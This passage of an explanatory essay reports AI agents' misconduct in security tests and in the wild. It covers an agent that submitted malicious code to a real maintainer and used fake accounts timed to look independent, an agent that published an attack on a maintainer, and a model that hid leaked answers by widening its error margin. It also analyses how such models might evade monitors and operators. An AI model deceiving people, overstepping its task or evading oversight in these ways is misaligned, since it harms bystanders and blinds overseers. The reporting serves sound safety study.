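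AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 found a public software project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge. It submitted malicious code and created fake identities to press one of the project's real volunteer maintainers to accept it. After someone warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent denied it and prepared a supporting comment from a second account. According to a summary of the model's reasoning in AISI's technical report, the comment should come a few minutes later "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent then used the first account to thank the second for its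 independent verification. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agent had two invented people back each other up and arranged the timing to hide the connection. This is a small persona network, and nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone.

The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had not forbidden the agents to manipulate people, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt made the challenge appear solvable only by going beyond the intended task. Some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions. Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given the internet access and the missing filters. AISI stresses that the public doesn't get models in this form. An influence operator's set-up might be closer to the test, since the agents need internet access and the operator may have chosen a model with weakened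 safeguards. The resemblance is only partial, though, because the filters AISI switched off were those against hacking.

#### Why the agent did it

AISI's explanation is that the agent was trying to complete its task. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute examined this further in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to submit the malicious code, gave it a summary of its work so far, and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. A simulator responded to everything the model then did, so nothing reached the internet.

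After about four additions, when the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the attack, it usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. After sixteen additions, it still attacked in every trial. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. All the bad arguments they found led to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability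 doesn't explain them.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They think it probably served only the assigned task, but add that this is difficult to analyse. If they are right, the fake identities were a means of completing that task. Neither they nor AISI report that the agent sought anything from the maintainer except help with the challenge.

Anthropic came to a similar view of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's findings, Anthropic was "fairly confident" that early versions misbehaved because they were trying to solve users' tasks by unwanted means, not because they had hidden goals. Developers have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but AISI, which doesn't sell models, reached much the same one about Mythos 5.

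#### How common it is

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic, in a separate analysis, replayed the incident from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated challenges to measure how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while no other model exceeded 8 per cent. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs its reasoning included the claim that the tool results were fabricated, so it may have been treating the attack as part of a game.

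Anthropic's newer models did much better. Mythos 5.1 delivered malicious code in 0.3 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also recognised far more often that they were being tested for alignment, or whether they act as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the models improved or only became better at spotting tests. This uncertainty matters because a model with a hidden goal would also have reason to behave well in a test it recognised.

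Severe incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. All four happened during cybersecurity tests.

Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how three models behaved in the first three of those incidents when signs emerged that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that the target was real and stopped. All three had the same kind of task, so a strong drive to finish it doesn't always override a model's restraint.

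### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun acted against Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer, outside any test. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision. It submitted a change to matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project required that a human who understood the code be involved.

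The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information and published an article about him. According to his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the article accused him of prejudice, claimed that he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as fact. He called the episode an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper".

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator claimed not to have ordered the article or read it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards. If this account is true, the operator had delegated the daily decisions and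 stopped checking them, although the agent was not part of a propaganda network.

The file describing the agent's personality included the instruction "Don't stand down" and invited the agent to edit the file as it learned who it was. The operator did not know when that instruction had appeared. Shambaugh suggests that the operator may have written a combative character and released it, or that the agent may have made itself more combative through repeated edits. He thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between.

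He estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These figures are the judgement of one well-informed victim. As evidence of autonomy, he points out that the code, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and that the long posts came too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. But the operator is unidentified, had reason to play down any involvement, and released no logs that would settle the matter.

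Even if the agent acted alone, the article doesn't show that it had a lasting goal. The operator had told the agent to contribute code, and the article pressured someone who had refused its code. The agent then apologised, went back to submitting changes and, as far as Shambaugh knows, attacked nobody else. An agent with a lasting grudge against maintainers would probably have behaved differently.

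The file is more worrying than the article because an agent that can edit its own standing instructions could add a new priority one day and start from it in every later session. Persona networks often have similar files. If the model could rewrite the doctrine file for the toll campaign, a passing remark about the councillor might become a permanent theme without any change to the model's parameters.

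Shambaugh's warning is close to the six-premise argument. He thinks the attack on him failed but would already work against the right person, and that in another generation or two such attacks will threaten the social order. Unlike the six premises, his warning doesn't depend on mass persuasion. Someone who gets one maintainer to accept malicious code can expose everybody who installs the software. "Enough people to matter" may therefore be one person with the right job, and a network too small to change public opinion in a town could be big enough.

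### Staying unnoticed

The unsanctioned activity at AISI began on 25 July, but the security team did not notice unusual traffic from one of the test systems until 28 July. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour. Nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. General monitoring had picked up the agent's use of Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

A misaligned model would be harder to detect in a persona network than in AISI's test, where a fake reviewer was a sign that something had gone wrong. The operator of the toll campaign ordered fake residents who pretend not to know one another, so an invented identity or a disguised connection wouldn't alarm him.

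The subject of the posts could still give the model away. Suppose it devotes 1 per cent of the network's 20,000 daily actions to attacking the councillor. A reviewer who reads 200 random actions each day has about an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one attack that day. To avoid this, the model would have to attack the councillor very rarely or work within the assigned subject, for instance by praising one of several politicians who oppose the toll. Either choice limits what it can achieve. Its chance of staying unnoticed depends heavily on whether the operator still checks the network's actions, because without checks it doesn't have to be careful.

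The operator could also read the model's reasoning, as AISI's investigators did when they learned why the second account had waited. Motivated reasoning makes this check less reliable, because a monitor may accept an excuse such as "the target is simulated". Järviniemi and colleagues write that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own incidents.

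Asking the model may not help either. In the replays, Mythos 5 could answer correctly that an attack would harm a real person, then carry it out when it resumed the task. An operator who asked whether the week's posts served the client might likewise get a sensible answer that did little to predict what the model would post next.

Models have also hidden misconduct during a single task. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview came across answers it wasn't supposed to see. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, it submitted the leaked value but widened its stated margin of error so the result wouldn't look implausibly precise. Anthropic did not see this in the final version.

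Hiding a private campaign for months would be much harder. The model would have to keep the same aim across many sessions, act on it through dozens of personas, and never leave a revealing log entry that the operator might happen to read. The AISI agent's attempt on the software project lasted about a day and a half, and an outsider spotted the malware before the attempt ended.

### Would a misaligned model bother?

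A model capable of running a secret campaign might not need a propagandist's accounts. The AISI agent opened its own accounts. A popular chat assistant already talks to large numbers of people under its own name and could try to sway them without a fake persona.

But opening accounts is sometimes difficult. In the 100 simulated challenges, when Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, the most common stated reason was a practical obstacle. In one run, Mythos 5 could not send email or get past GitHub's test for blocking automated sign-ups. Influence operators have already solved such problems, and their accounts may have histories and followers that new accounts lack.

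This reply supports only part of the argument. Ready-made accounts are most useful to a model that can't easily get its own, but such a model is also less likely to be able to deceive its operator for months. The argument works best for a model of intermediate ability, or for one that doesn't seek out a network but uses one that somebody has put it in charge of.

Another objection is that a network's work is too scattered for a model to carry out a private plan. The personas may run in separate sessions, and the operator may change models from month to month, so a model that tried to undermine the councillor might never get to act a second time. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, switched between several models from several companies.

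Shared files weaken this objection, because they carry instructions from one session or model to the next. Agents can also leave messages for one another. In AISI's test, one agent posted public notes on GitHub that offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. The agents all had the same assignment, though, so their cooperation doesn't show that agents would pass on an aim that nobody had given them. A new model might also ignore or refuse an instruction to pursue such an aim, and an operator can find a plan that is stored in a file.

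Many cases that look like intent would probably be drift, like the rise in false claims in El and Zou's experiment. Marta might keep attacking the councillor only because the attacks drew replies. Drift can happen whenever the measure of success rewards the wrong thing, so it should be much more common than secret political programmes in models.

The cause of the model's behavior may not matter to the councillor, since the posts are the same, but it should matter to the operator because the remedies differ. Drift should fade once he corrects the feedback or the file. A model with a goal of its own might comply while he is watching and then continue through another persona. Motivated reasoning is an awkward case between the two, because the model may have no hidden goal but can still argue its way around a correction. Mythos 5 did this in a few of the trials where its summary told it not to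 attack.

### What people can do with the same network

A human operator with a harmful aim needs far less to go right. The model only has to do as he asks. It needs no goals of its own, and he doesn't have to delegate the daily decisions or stop checking them. With the same invented numbers for reach and outside checks, and a 90 per cent chance that the model complies, the chance of serious harm is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 4.5 per cent, which is more than a hundred times the figure for the misaligned model.

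In the documented cases, people ordered the false stories in Bangladesh, the impersonation of the Iranian activist and the smears in Malaysia. There is no published case of a model taking over an influence operation for its own goals.

Misalignment could still add a danger that human misuse doesn't. A human operator directs his own network and perhaps a few others, and rivals work against him. A misaligned model's goals, such as an unintended political tilt, could show up in every network that ran on it, and the networks' owners would have no reason to tell each other what they had noticed.

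Each danger can also make the other worse. Shambaugh points out that if an agent can drift into publishing a personal attack, somebody could easily make one do it deliberately. Investigators who find such an attack need to know whether the agent drifted or followed orders. Arresting the operator would leave a misaligned model running in other people's networks, and an operator who ordered the attack could give the same orders to another model if the first were withdrawn.
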